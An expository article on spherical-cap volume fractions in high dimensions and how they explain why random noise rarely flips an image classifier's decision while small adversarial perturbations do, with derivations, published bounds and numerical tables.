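# Spherical caps in high dimensions and the chance that random noise changes a classifier's decision

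## Random and worst-case perturbations of a classifier's input

A spherical cap is the part of a ball that a flat plane cuts off. In machine learning, caps help measure how likely random noise is to change the answer of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into classes. If the surface separating one class from another is flat near the input, the noise that changes the answer fills a spherical cap, and the chance of a change equals the cap's share of the ball. Nobody disputes this geometry, but researchers have drawn conclusions from it about the reliability of classifiers that can sound contradictory.

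### Inputs as points, classes as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs long used to test image classifiers, stores each picture of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 values. Krizhevsky's home page for the dataset gives their order as 1,024 values for red, then 1,024 for green and 1,024 for blue. If each value is a coordinate, the picture is a point in a space of n = 3,072 dimensions. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for work with the larger ImageNet collection, is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

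The distance between two points in this space is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate, so small changes in many coordinates add up. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates by 0.01 moves the point by 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55.

A classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. It does this for every point in the space, including the great majority that look like television static. This divides the space into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the surface where regions meet and the top two scores are equal. The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. Its output depends on the sign of w·x + b, where x is the input, w is a fixed list of n weights and b is a constant, so its boundary is the flat surface w·x + b = 0, called a hyperplane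 or simply a plane. Neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple units, can have far more complicated boundaries.

Add a vector r to the input and the output may change. The boundary distance, ε, is the length of the shortest r that changes it:

ε(x) = min { ‖r‖ : the classifier labels x + r differently from x }

By convention, a vector that lands exactly on the boundary counts as a change. For a linear classifier, ε is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, and the shortest r is perpendicular to the plane. For a large neural network, no one can compute ε exactly in practice. Most researchers instead run a search algorithm and report the distance to the nearest error it finds, which is an upper limit on ε. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) do this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

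A perturbation chosen to change the classifier's decision is a worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, distinguish three definitions of a changed decision: the new label may differ from the classifier's old label, the true label of the altered input, or the true label of the original. These definitions nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to alter what the picture shows. The definition of ε above uses the classifier's old label, so it doesn't require knowing the true label.

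A classifier can be perfectly accurate on its data and still have a very small boundary distance. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example with images of 5 by 5 pixels, each containing a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is raised by a small amount a in the vertical-line images and lowered by the same amount in the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can then label every image correctly by adding up the pixels and comparing the total with that of an unshifted line, ignoring the line's direction. Its boundary distance is a√n, where n is the number of pixels. With a = 0.02 and n = 25, a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over the pixels, takes any image to the boundary, whereas redrawing a vertical line as a horizontal one takes a perturbation of length about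 2.8.

### Noise ball, plane and cap

Suppose now that the perturbation r is random, and that the perturbed input is equally likely to be any point in the ball of radius δ around the original input. The radius δ is the noise radius, and the crossing probability is the chance that r changes the classifier's decision.

The setup varies slightly between papers. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, draws the noise only from the surface of the ball and uses the probability that the label stays the same, which is one minus the crossing probability. Fawzi and colleagues (2015) set a limit on the crossing probability and look for the largest noise radius that stays within it. Ford and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate, which gives perturbations of length close to σ√n. In thousands of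 dimensions, the choice of noise distribution matters little once the lengths match, because almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface and almost all Gaussian noise lies near a single sphere.

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents the central picture in its simplest form. Noise moves the input to a uniformly random point in a ball of radius δ centred on it. The decision boundary lies at distance ε from the input and is flat wherever the ball reaches it. If δ is smaller than ε, the ball does not reach the boundary, so the noise cannot change the label. If δ is larger, the boundary cuts the ball into two unequal pieces. The larger piece contains the input, and noise that lands there does not change the label. The smaller piece, beyond the boundary, is a spherical cap. The probability of crossing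 the boundary is the cap's volume divided by the ball's volume.

The cap's shape is described by one angle, its angular radius θ. The perpendicular line from the input to the plane has length ε, and a line from the input to any point on the cap's rim has length δ. These are two sides of a right-angled triangle, with δ as the hypotenuse, so the angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = ε/δ. When the input is on the boundary, ε is zero, θ is 90 degrees and the cap is half the ball. As δ shrinks towards ε, θ approaches zero and the cap vanishes. A flat boundary therefore never gives a crossing probability above one half, however strong the noise.

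A two-dimensional drawing overstates the risk that random noise changes the classifier's decision. With noise of twice the boundary distance, θ is 60 degrees and the cap fills about a fifth of a flat disc. At the same angle, the cap's share of an n-dimensional ball shrinks exponentially as n grows. A random perturbation spreads its length over n directions, and only the part along the cap's axis moves the input toward the plane, whereas the worst-case perturbation puts its whole length into that one direction.

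### The conjecture of 2013

An experimental finding made this geometry important. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and found changes so small that people could barely see them. In one comparison on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, a network had 51% accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, and 0% under chosen changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The noise moves an image a distance of about 28 in the 784-dimensional space, and the chosen changes move it about 1.7. The 0% is expected, since the search was for changes that cause errors. It is surprising that such short changes were enough, because the same kind of network still labelled half the digits correctly after a random displacement more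 than sixteen times as long.

Later work has repeated the pattern on many networks and datasets, and Sutton and colleagues call it the "paradox of apparent stability".

Szegedy and colleagues suggested, as a "possible explanation", that the inputs that fool a network have extremely low probability, so a test set rarely or never contains one, but that they are also "dense (much like the rational numbers)" and lie near virtually every test case. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the analogy with a classifier on the real line that separates positive from negative numbers but gives the wrong answer on every rational number. A number picked at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier passes any random test. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so there is always a nearby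 input that the classifier gets wrong. Tanay and Griffin then asked why training would ever produce such a strange rule.

The spherical cap shows how points with a different label can be close to an input yet rarely reached by random noise. Every point beyond a flat decision boundary has the other label, so these points form one solid region, not scattered pockets. An input at distance ε from the boundary is close to that region, but noise almost never lands there. Goodfellow and colleagues took a step toward this explanation in 2014, when they attributed the vulnerability of networks to their largely linear behaviour. Earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

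In 2026, Kůrková returned to the conjecture and separated its two claims, that fooling inputs have low probability and that they are dense. The result covers networks of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The decision regions of such a network have flat faces, so an input at some positive distance from every face sits inside a small ball in which the label never changes. Fooling inputs cannot come arbitrarily close to that input, so they are not dense for these networks. Kůrková considers the low-probability claim confirmed, but the probability in the theorem is that of random noise around a fixed input, while the 2013 conjecture also concerned natural images in a test set. The cap argument applies directly to the noise and only indirectly to the test set. It also takes ε as given, so it can explain why noise fails to cross a nearby boundary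 but not why training leaves the boundary so near.

That second problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe the origins of adversarial examples as mysterious after more than a decade of work. They give figures for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% robust accuracy, which means that the network either misclassified a test image to begin with or could be made to misclassify it by changing each coordinate by at most 8/255. Such a change has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74. Training on adversarial examples helps considerably. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reaches 93.6% ordinary accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against changes of the same size. Nearly one in five of all test images are therefore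 labelled correctly without an attack but incorrectly under one.

Dimension seems to contribute to classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used the same images at a range of resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the dimension n increased. They leave open whether this is because of how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data or because of the networks' architecture.

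### Three readings of one picture

The problem involves four quantities: the dimension n, the boundary distance ε, the noise radius δ and the crossing probability. Researchers differ in which of these they take as known, which explains much of why they reach such different conclusions.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) find that, for a given small ε, a classifier can tolerate random noise of order √n times ε, provided the boundary does not curve too much. They call this a "blessing of dimensionality". Kůrková's theorem belongs to the same line of thought, in which high dimension protects classifiers from noise.

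Sutton and colleagues see the same small probability as a problem for someone who does not know ε and hopes to discover it by testing. Thousands of noisy copies of an input may all keep their label even though a far smaller chosen perturbation would change it. In their view, random testing therefore misses the weaknesses that an attacker can find.

Ford and colleagues begin with networks that do make errors under noise. A plane that cuts off even 1% of a high-dimensional sphere must pass very close to the centre, so they infer how near the boundary is from a measurable error rate under noise. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) had made a similar inference from a classifier's errors over a whole data distribution, using an artificial problem where the data lie on two concentric spheres.

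## How a cap's share of the ball depends on its angle and the dimension

The cap fraction, meaning the cap's volume divided by the ball's, depends only on the angular radius θ and the dimension n. Scaling a ball and its cap together by a factor δ multiplies both volumes by δⁿ, so their ratio stays the same and it is enough to study a ball of radius 1. The cutting plane then lies at height cos θ above the centre, measured along the cap's axis, and the cap is the part of the ball at or above that height.

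### Slices of a ball

Cut the ball with a plane perpendicular to the axis at height t. The slice is itself a ball with one dimension fewer, and by Pythagoras its radius is √(1 − t²). The volume of an (n−1)-dimensional ball grows as the (n−1)th power of its radius, so

volume of the slice at height t ∝ (1 − t²)^((n−1)/2)

In three dimensions, the slice at height 0.1 has 99% of the area of the central slice. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the same slice has 0.99 to the power 1,535.5 of the central slice's volume, or about two parts in ten million. The slices shrink so fast that nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the central plane. The equator is where that plane meets the surface, and the concentration of volume around the equator is the simplest case of concentration of measure.

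Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, illustrates the effect by fixing the ball's volume at 1 instead of its radius. The radius then grows with dimension, roughly as √(n/(2πe)), and reaches about 13.4 at n = 3,072. In high dimensions, about 96% of the volume still lies within a distance of ½ from the central plane, because the distribution of volume along the axis approaches a normal curve whose variance, 1/(2πe), does not depend on n. As a fraction of the radius, the width of this band shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

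Because the axis was arbitrary, the volume lies close to every plane through the centre. Most of it is still far from the centre itself, where all these planes meet. Klartag (2026), in *Isoperimetry and Convex Geometry in High Dimensions*, shows this by shrinking the ball by a factor 1 − 1/n, which multiplies its volume by (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is less than one half, so more than half of the volume lies within 1/n of the surface. A point near the surface can be close to each coordinate plane because the squares of its n coordinates add up to nearly 1, which makes a typical coordinate about 1/√n.

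### The exact fraction

Adding up the slices from height cos θ to the top, and dividing by the sum over the whole ball, gives the cap fraction. Call it F(n, θ):

F(n, θ) = ∫ from cos θ to 1 of (1 − t²)^((n−1)/2) dt ÷ ∫ from −1 to 1 of (1 − t²)^((n−1)/2) dt

The substitution s = 1 − t² turns these integrals into a standard function. As t runs from cos θ up to 1, s runs from sin²θ down to 0, and dt contributes a factor 1/(2√(1 − s)). The result, for θ up to 90 degrees, is

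F(n, θ) = ½ · I(sin²θ; (n+1)/2, ½)

Here I is the regularized incomplete beta function, which has the definition

I(x; a, b) = ∫ from 0 to x of s^(a−1) (1 − s)^(b−1) ds ÷ ∫ from 0 to 1 of s^(a−1) (1 − s)^(b−1) ds

The function is called "incomplete" because the integral in the numerator stops at x, and "regularized" because that integral is divided by the complete integral, which makes the function rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. In the cap formula, the function is the chance that a random point in the upper half of the ball lies in the cap, and the factor ½ is the chance that a random point in the ball is in the upper half.

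*Concise Formulas for the Area and Volume of a Hyperspherical Cap* (Li, 2011) gives this formula and its counterpart for surface area. Earlier work used recursions, or finite series with separate versions for even and odd n. Li's formula works for both even and odd n, and the function it uses, the regularized incomplete beta function, is available as betainc in MATLAB and pbeta in R.

In three dimensions the integral is elementary and the formula reduces to (2 + cos θ)(1 − cos θ)²/4. At 60 degrees the fraction is 0.156, a little less than in a flat disc, where a cap of the same angle fills about one fifth. In high dimensions the fraction can be too small for ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻³²⁴ and returns zero. Some of the fractions below are smaller than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so a program has to work with their logarithms. Closed-form bounds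 avoid this problem and also make clear why the fraction becomes so small.

### Caps on the surface

Many results concern the sphere, the surface of the ball, and compare areas. Write S(n, θ) for the area of the curved part of the cap divided by the area of the whole sphere. Li's formula for it differs from the volume formula only in the first parameter:

S(n, θ) = ½ · I(sin²θ; (n−1)/2, ½)

For the ordinary sphere, n = 3, this is ½(1 − cos θ). The part of the globe north of latitude 30 degrees is a cap with θ = 60 degrees, and it covers a quarter of the surface. The part of the solid ball above the same plane holds 0.156 of the volume. This fraction is smaller because points inside the ball are nearer the centre, so fewer of them lie above the plane.

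Comparing the two formulas shows that raising n by 2 in the surface version gives the volume version. In symbols,

F(n, θ) = S(n + 2, θ)

Klartag proves that if a point is uniformly distributed on a sphere in n + 2 dimensions, dropping its last two coordinates gives a point uniformly distributed in the solid n-dimensional ball. Whether a point lies in a cap depends only on its height, which is one of the coordinates kept, so a cap has the same share of the ball as the corresponding cap has of the sphere. The lowest case goes back to Archimedes. On an ordinary sphere, the height of a random point is uniform between −1 and 1, so a cap's area is proportional to its height.

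Because of this identity, every bound on surface caps also applies to volume caps, with the dimension shifted by two.

### Fitting the cap inside a half-ball

The simplest useful bound is

F(n, θ) ≤ ½ · sinⁿθ

Sutton and colleagues prove it by enclosing the cap in half of a smaller ball. Let e be the unit vector along the cap's axis and let p = (cos θ)e be the centre of the cap's flat face. Any point x in the cap has length at most 1 and height x·e at least cos θ.

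The squared distance from x to p is

‖x − p‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 cos θ (x·e) + cos²θ

The first term on the right is at most 1. In the middle term x·e is at least cos θ, so that term takes away at least 2 cos²θ. Hence

‖x − p‖² ≤ 1 − 2 cos²θ + cos²θ = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

Every point of the cap therefore lies within sin θ of p. The cap also lies above the plane through p that cuts it off, so it sits inside the upper half of a ball with centre p and radius sin θ. This half-ball has ½ sinⁿθ times the volume of the unit ball, so the cap's share of the unit ball is at most ½ sinⁿθ. The bound holds for every θ up to 90 degrees, where the cap and the half-ball coincide and both sides of the inequality equal one half.

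A trick that Klartag uses on the sphere proves the same inequality without a picture. We replace the random point in the ball with a random point on the sphere in n + 2 dimensions. The probability that its first coordinate exceeds cos θ is half the probability that the square of that coordinate exceeds cos²θ. Adding the square of a second coordinate can only make it more likely that the total exceeds cos²θ. If the two squares sum to at least cos²θ, the squares of the other n coordinates sum to at most sin²θ. Those n coordinates are uniformly distributed in an n-dimensional ball, so the probability of this is exactly sinⁿθ.

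How much does the half-ball waste? At height s above the flat face, the slice of the half-ball has squared radius sin²θ − s². The slice of the cap has squared radius sin²θ − 2s cos θ − s², because the cap's side slopes inward from the rim at once, while the half-ball's side starts out vertical. In high dimensions this difference at the rim matters a great deal. Most of the cap's volume lies within about sin²θ/(n cos θ) of its flat face, and most of the half-ball's within about sin θ/√n of it. Integrating both profiles shows that, for a fixed angle and large n, the bound exceeds the true fraction by a factor of about

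√(πn/2) · cos θ / sin θ

At 80 degrees and n = 3,072 that is roughly 12, a small error for a quantity near 10⁻²².

### Surface bounds and the true rate per dimension

An upper bound alone leaves open whether the fraction might fall much faster than sinⁿθ. Aubrun and Szarek, in *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces*, close that gap with bounds on the surface fraction from both sides:

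sinⁿ⁻¹θ / (√(2π) κₙ) ≤ S(n, θ) ≤ sinⁿ⁻¹θ / (√(2π) κₙ cos θ)

The constant κₙ is the average length of a vector of n independent standard normal numbers. It lies between √(n−1) and √n, so it is approximately √n for large n.

The curved surface of the cap rises from a flat (n−1)-dimensional disc of radius sin θ and has at least the disc's area, which gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, consider a cone over the disc that touches the sphere all along the rim. Because both the cap and the cone are convex and the cone contains the cap, the cone's surface area is at least as large. The side of the cone has 1/cos θ times the area of the disc, which gives the bound. Aubrun and Szarek also state a sharper lower bound, with cos(θ/2) in the denominator, which corresponds to a smaller cone inside the cap with its tip at the pole.

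The upper bound is 1/cos θ times the lower bound in every dimension. The two are nearly equal for narrow caps and far apart for θ near 90 degrees, and at 90 degrees the upper bound is infinite. At a fixed angle in between, the upper bound is the one that becomes accurate as n grows. When shifted by two dimensions to apply to volumes, it gives 1.54 × 10⁻²² at 80 degrees and n = 3,072, compared with an exact fraction of 1.52 × 10⁻²².

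If we take the nth root of all three quantities in the inequality and let n grow, the roots of κₙ and cos θ tend to 1, leaving only sin θ. In the long run, each additional dimension therefore multiplies the cap fraction by about sin θ, so the fraction decays exponentially at the rate ln(1/sin θ) per dimension. At 60 degrees, the fraction falls by a factor of ten about every 16 dimensions. The same drop takes about 150 dimensions at 80 degrees, about 604 at 85 degrees, and about 15,100 at 89 degrees.

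The literature contains cap bounds with exponents n − 1, n and n + 1, which can look like a disagreement or a misprint. The exponent n − 1 belongs to surface areas: Aubrun and Szarek show that S(n, θ) is at most ½·sinⁿ⁻¹θ, by comparing the curved surface of the cap with half a sphere of radius sin θ. The exponent n comes from the same comparison between volumes, as in the half-ball proof. The exponent n + 1 appears when one carries the surface bound over to volumes through F(n, θ) = S(n + 2, θ):

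F(n, θ) ≤ ½ · sinⁿ⁺¹θ

This is stronger than the half-ball bound by a single factor of sin θ. At 80 degrees that factor is 0.985, which makes no practical difference. The gain is noticeable only for narrow caps, whose share of the ball is tiny under any of these formulas.

### Bounds in terms of height

In probability and convex geometry, a different form of bound is more common. Ball's lemma states that

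S(n, θ) ≤ exp(−n·cos²θ/2)

and the identity between surfaces and volumes extends it to F(n, θ), which is smaller. The proof resembles the half-ball argument. Join every point of the surface cap to the centre of the sphere, which produces a solid cone with a rounded end. The cone's share of the ball's volume equals the cap's share of the sphere's area. If cos θ is at most 1/√2, so that θ is at least 45 degrees, the cone fits inside a ball of radius sin θ centred at the point p from before. Its share is then at most sinⁿθ, or (1 − cos²θ)^(n/2), and the inequality 1 − u ≤ e^(−u) finishes the proof.

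For caps with angles under 45 degrees, that smaller ball no longer reaches the centre of the sphere, so it can't contain the cone. A ball of radius 1/(2 cos θ) whose surface passes through the centre does contain it. This radius is below exp(−cos²θ/2) for all such angles, so the lemma still holds.

The lemma was originally meant for a covering problem. If each cap takes up an exponentially small part of the sphere, then covering the sphere takes exponentially many caps, and a body with flat faces needs exponentially many faces to approximate a ball.

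Ball's bound, exp(−n·cos²θ/2), is always at least twice the half-ball bound on the volume fraction, ½·sinⁿθ, because sinⁿθ = (1 − cos²θ)^(n/2) ≤ exp(−n·cos²θ/2). In *Optimal Constants in Concentration Inequalities on the Sphere*, Aubrun, Jenkinson and Szarek (2024) consider every function on the sphere that changes by no more than the distance moved. They prove that, for n ≥ 3, such a function exceeds its median by t or more on at most a fraction ½·exp(−nt²/2) of the sphere. The height of a point is such a function and has median zero, so setting t = cos θ gives half of Ball's bound on the cap.

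Even with the better constant, the exponential form loses something in the rate. The true rate has the expansion

ln(1/sin θ) = cos²θ/2 + cos⁴θ/4 + cos⁶θ/6 + …

and Ball's lemma keeps only the first term. Near the equator, where cos θ is small, the rest hardly matters. At 60 degrees the true rate is 0.144 per dimension and the lemma gives 0.125, a gap that looks harmless until one multiplies it by several thousand dimensions. Aubrun and Szarek record an intermediate version due to Jenkinson, ½·exp(−nβ²/2), where β is the angle in radians between the cap's rim and the equator. At 60 degrees its rate is 0.137.

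The exponential form is useful because it depends on n and cos θ only through the product n·cos²θ. This makes it easy to see how close to the centre a plane must pass, in a given dimension, to cut off a cap of appreciable size.

### What counts as a wide cap

The angle θ runs from the cap's axis to its rim, so the cap's full width as seen from the centre is 2θ. A cap with θ = 80 degrees, for example, is 160 degrees wide. Confusing the two measures greatly changes the result. A cap 60 degrees wide has θ = 30 degrees and a factor of 0.5 per dimension, whereas a cap with θ = 60 degrees has a factor of 0.866.

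Authors also measure a cap's size in other ways. Ball's ε-cap has its plane at height ε, so ε equals cos θ. Elsewhere in the same lectures, a cap's radius r is the straight-line distance from the pole to the rim, which equals 2 sin(θ/2). Ball's lower bound for a cap's share of the sphere, ½(r/2)ⁿ⁻¹, therefore equals ½·sinⁿ⁻¹(θ/2). The bound is correct but far below the true share for wide caps, since at 60 degrees it halves with each added dimension.

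For any fixed angle θ below 90 degrees, sin θ is below 1, so the cap's share of the ball eventually decays exponentially as the dimension grows, even if the cap is almost a hemisphere. At 89 degrees, the plane that cuts off the cap is less than 2% of the radius from the centre. This cap holds 48.7% of the ball in three dimensions, but only about six trillionths of it in 150,528 dimensions, the size of a common ImageNet input.

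For a cap to keep a constant share of the ball as n grows, its plane must approach the centre, at a distance of order 1/√n. If the distance is exactly 1/√n, the cap holds a fraction 0.115 of the ball in 3 dimensions (at an angle of about 54.7 degrees), 0.157 in 100 (84.3 degrees) and 0.159 in 3,072 (89.0 degrees). The fraction stays at 0.159 in higher dimensions, including 150,528, where the angle is about 89.85 degrees. On a drawing, the last two caps would look the same as a hemisphere or the 89-degree cap that holds almost none of the ball in 150,528 dimensions.

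### The normal approximation

The limit of 0.159 is the chance that a standard normal variable falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. In general,

F(n, θ) ≈ Φ(−√n · cos θ)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ(−z) is the chance of a value below −z. The reason is visible in the slices. For small t, (1 − t²)^((n−1)/2) is close to exp(−nt²/2), which is the normal curve with standard deviation 1/√n.

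Near the equator, where z = √n·cos θ stays fixed as n grows, the half-ball bound tends to ½·exp(−z²/2). This limit is 0.303 at z = 1, where the cap's true share tends to 0.159, and 0.0056 at z = 3, where the true share tends to 0.0013. The normal approximation is much more accurate in this region.

Exact fractions from Li's volume formula appear below beside two upper bounds and the normal approximation.

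| θ | n | Exact cap fraction | ½·sinⁿθ | exp(−n·cos²θ/2) | Φ(−√n·cos θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 3 | 0.156 | 0.325 | 0.687 | 0.193 |
| 60° | 100 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 60° | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ |
| 60° | 150,528 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸¹⁷² | 4.2 × 10⁻⁸¹⁷⁵ |
| 80° | 3 | 0.371 | 0.478 | 0.956 | 0.382 |
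| 80° | 100 | 0.0397 | 0.108 | 0.221 | 0.0412 |
| 80° | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁻²² | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 7.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 3.1 × 10⁻²² |
| 80° | 150,528 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰² | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹⁸⁶ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹⁸⁸ |
| 85° | 3 | 0.435 | 0.494 | 0.989 | 0.440 |
| 85° | 100 | 0.191 | 0.342 | 0.684 | 0.192 |
| 85° | 3,072 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 85° | 150,528 | 6.8 × 10⁻²⁵² | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁵⁰ | 5.1 × 10⁻²⁴⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻²⁵¹ |
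| 89° | 3 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |
| 89° | 100 | 0.431 | 0.492 | 0.985 | 0.431 |
| 89° | 3,072 | 0.167 | 0.313 | 0.626 | 0.167 |
| 89° | 150,528 | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² | 5.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹² |

In these rows, the half-ball bound is off by a factor of at most about 280, even where the fraction has thousands of zeros after the decimal point. Ball's bound and the normal approximation work well at 89 degrees but are very inaccurate at 60. With n = 3,072 and θ = 60 degrees, the normal approximation is too large by a factor of about 10²⁵.

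Klartag's error estimate explains the failure. When the ball is rescaled to radius √n, the density of heights differs from the normal density by at most a constant divided by n. This bound is on the absolute error, so far from the equator, where both densities are much smaller than 1/n, the densities can differ by any factor and still satisfy it. The same proof contains a finer comparison for √n·cos θ below n^(1/4), where the exponents of the two densities differ by an amount of order (n²·cos⁴θ + 1)/n.

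In practice the leading error is a factor of about exp(n·cos⁴θ/4), by which the normal approximation overstates the cap. It is close to 1 only if cos θ is well below n^(−1/4). That threshold corresponds to 82.3 degrees in 3,072 dimensions and to 87.1 degrees in 150,528. At 85 degrees the approximation is therefore about 5% too high in the smaller of these dimensions and about nine times too high in the larger. For caps beyond its range, the upper bound of Aubrun and Szarek, carried over to volumes, provides a replacement:

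F(n, θ) ≈ sinⁿ⁺¹θ / (√(2πn) · cos θ)

This formula is usable when √n·cos θ is above about 3. Its error is around 10% at that value and shrinks as the plane moves further from the centre.

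## The chance that uniform noise crosses a flat boundary

For noise uniform in a ball and a decision boundary that is a plane, the crossing probability is the cap fraction F(n, θ) at the angle where cos θ = ε/δ. This is the flat-boundary formula:

crossing probability = F(n, θ) with cos θ = ε/δ, if δ ≥ ε

crossing probability = 0, if δ < ε

The position of the input and the tilt of the plane have dropped out, and ε and δ matter only through their ratio. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), a study of classifiers that take a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, uses a form of the cap volume that takes this ratio directly:

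F(n, θ) = I((1 − ε/δ)/2; (n+1)/2, (n+1)/2)

Here I is the regularized incomplete beta function, as in Li's formula. The two expressions are equal, and this one is convenient when ε/δ is known and the angle isn't needed.

### Noise in a ball

Theorem 1 of Sutton and colleagues puts a simple ceiling on this probability. Suppose a plane passes at distance ε > 0 from an input, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius δ ≥ ε around that input. Then

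crossing probability ≤ ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

To prove the bound, let ν be the unit vector pointing from the input perpendicularly toward the plane. A perturbation r moves the input a distance r·ν toward the plane, regardless of its components in the other n − 1 directions, so the label changes exactly when r·ν ≥ ε. The perturbations of length at most δ that satisfy this condition form a cap of height δ − ε. Dividing all lengths by δ gives a cap of the unit ball, cut off by a plane at distance ε/δ = cos θ from the center. By the half-ball argument of the previous section, this cap contains at most ½ sinⁿθ of the ball's volume. Since sin²θ = 1 − ε²/δ², this is the bound in the theorem.

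If δ/ε is fixed, each added dimension multiplies the bound by √(1 − ε²/δ²). This factor is 0.866 when the noise size δ is twice the boundary distance ε, and 0.995 when it is ten times that distance.

### Noise on a sphere

Kůrková proves a companion result for a Heaviside perceptron, a unit that outputs 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The noise is uniform on the sphere of radius δ. Theorem 3.1 covers three cases, given here as crossing probabilities:

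- if 0 < ε ≤ δ, the probability is below exp(−nε²/(2δ²));
- if ε = 0, it is exactly one half;
- if δ < ε, it is zero.

The first case applies Ball's lemma, exp(−n·cos²θ/2), to the cap with cos θ = ε/δ. The other two cases hold in any number of dimensions, so dimension matters only when the noise can reach the plane and the input is not already on it.

Both theorems therefore bound the size of the same cap. Sutton and colleagues bound its volume and Kůrková bounds its surface area, but this difference matters less than the form of the bound. Kůrková's exponential is as loose as Ball's lemma, and it reaches 1 at ε = 0, so that case has to be stated separately. For noise on a sphere, the surface bound ½ sinⁿ⁻¹θ from the previous section gives a sharper version, ½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^((n−1)/2).

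### An example in 3,072 dimensions

The table shows the probability that noise in a ball crosses a flat boundary at distance ε, for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image and four radii δ. It also shows both bounds and the normal approximation Φ(−√n·ε/δ). The last column is the average number of random samples needed to get one crossing, which is one divided by the exact probability.

| δ/ε | θ | Exact probability | Sutton and colleagues' bound | Kůrková's bound | Normal approximation | Samples for one expected crossing |
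|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.0° | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁹³ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶⁹ | 6.5 × 10¹⁹³ |
| 5 | 78.5° | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻²⁷ | 7.4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 4.9 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 84.3° | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.3 × 10⁷ |
| 50 | 88.9° | 0.134 | 0.270 | 0.541 | 0.134 | 7.5 |

At a million classifications per second, the 73 million samples in the third row would take a little over a minute, and those in the second row would take about 10¹⁵ years. Noise five times as long as in the third row, or 50 times the boundary distance, crosses the boundary about once in seven or eight tries.

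If the crossing probability p is small, 1/p samples contain one crossing on average, but the chance that they contain at least one is about 63%. A 95% chance requires about 3/p samples, or roughly 220 million at δ = 10ε.

An upper bound on the probability gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to expect one misclassification. Sutton and colleagues conclude from their bound that this number grows exponentially with the dimension. At δ = 10ε, their bound implies that a tester would need at least 10 million samples on average, which is about a seventh of the true figure.

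### Crossings become common near δ = ε√n

The jump between the last two rows has a simple cause. A typical coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is about 1/√n, so noise of length δ typically moves the input about δ/√n toward the plane or away from it. The plane is ε away, so typical noise reaches it only when δ/√n is about ε, that is, when

δ ≈ ε√n

This threshold is 55ε in 3,072 dimensions and 388ε in 150,528.

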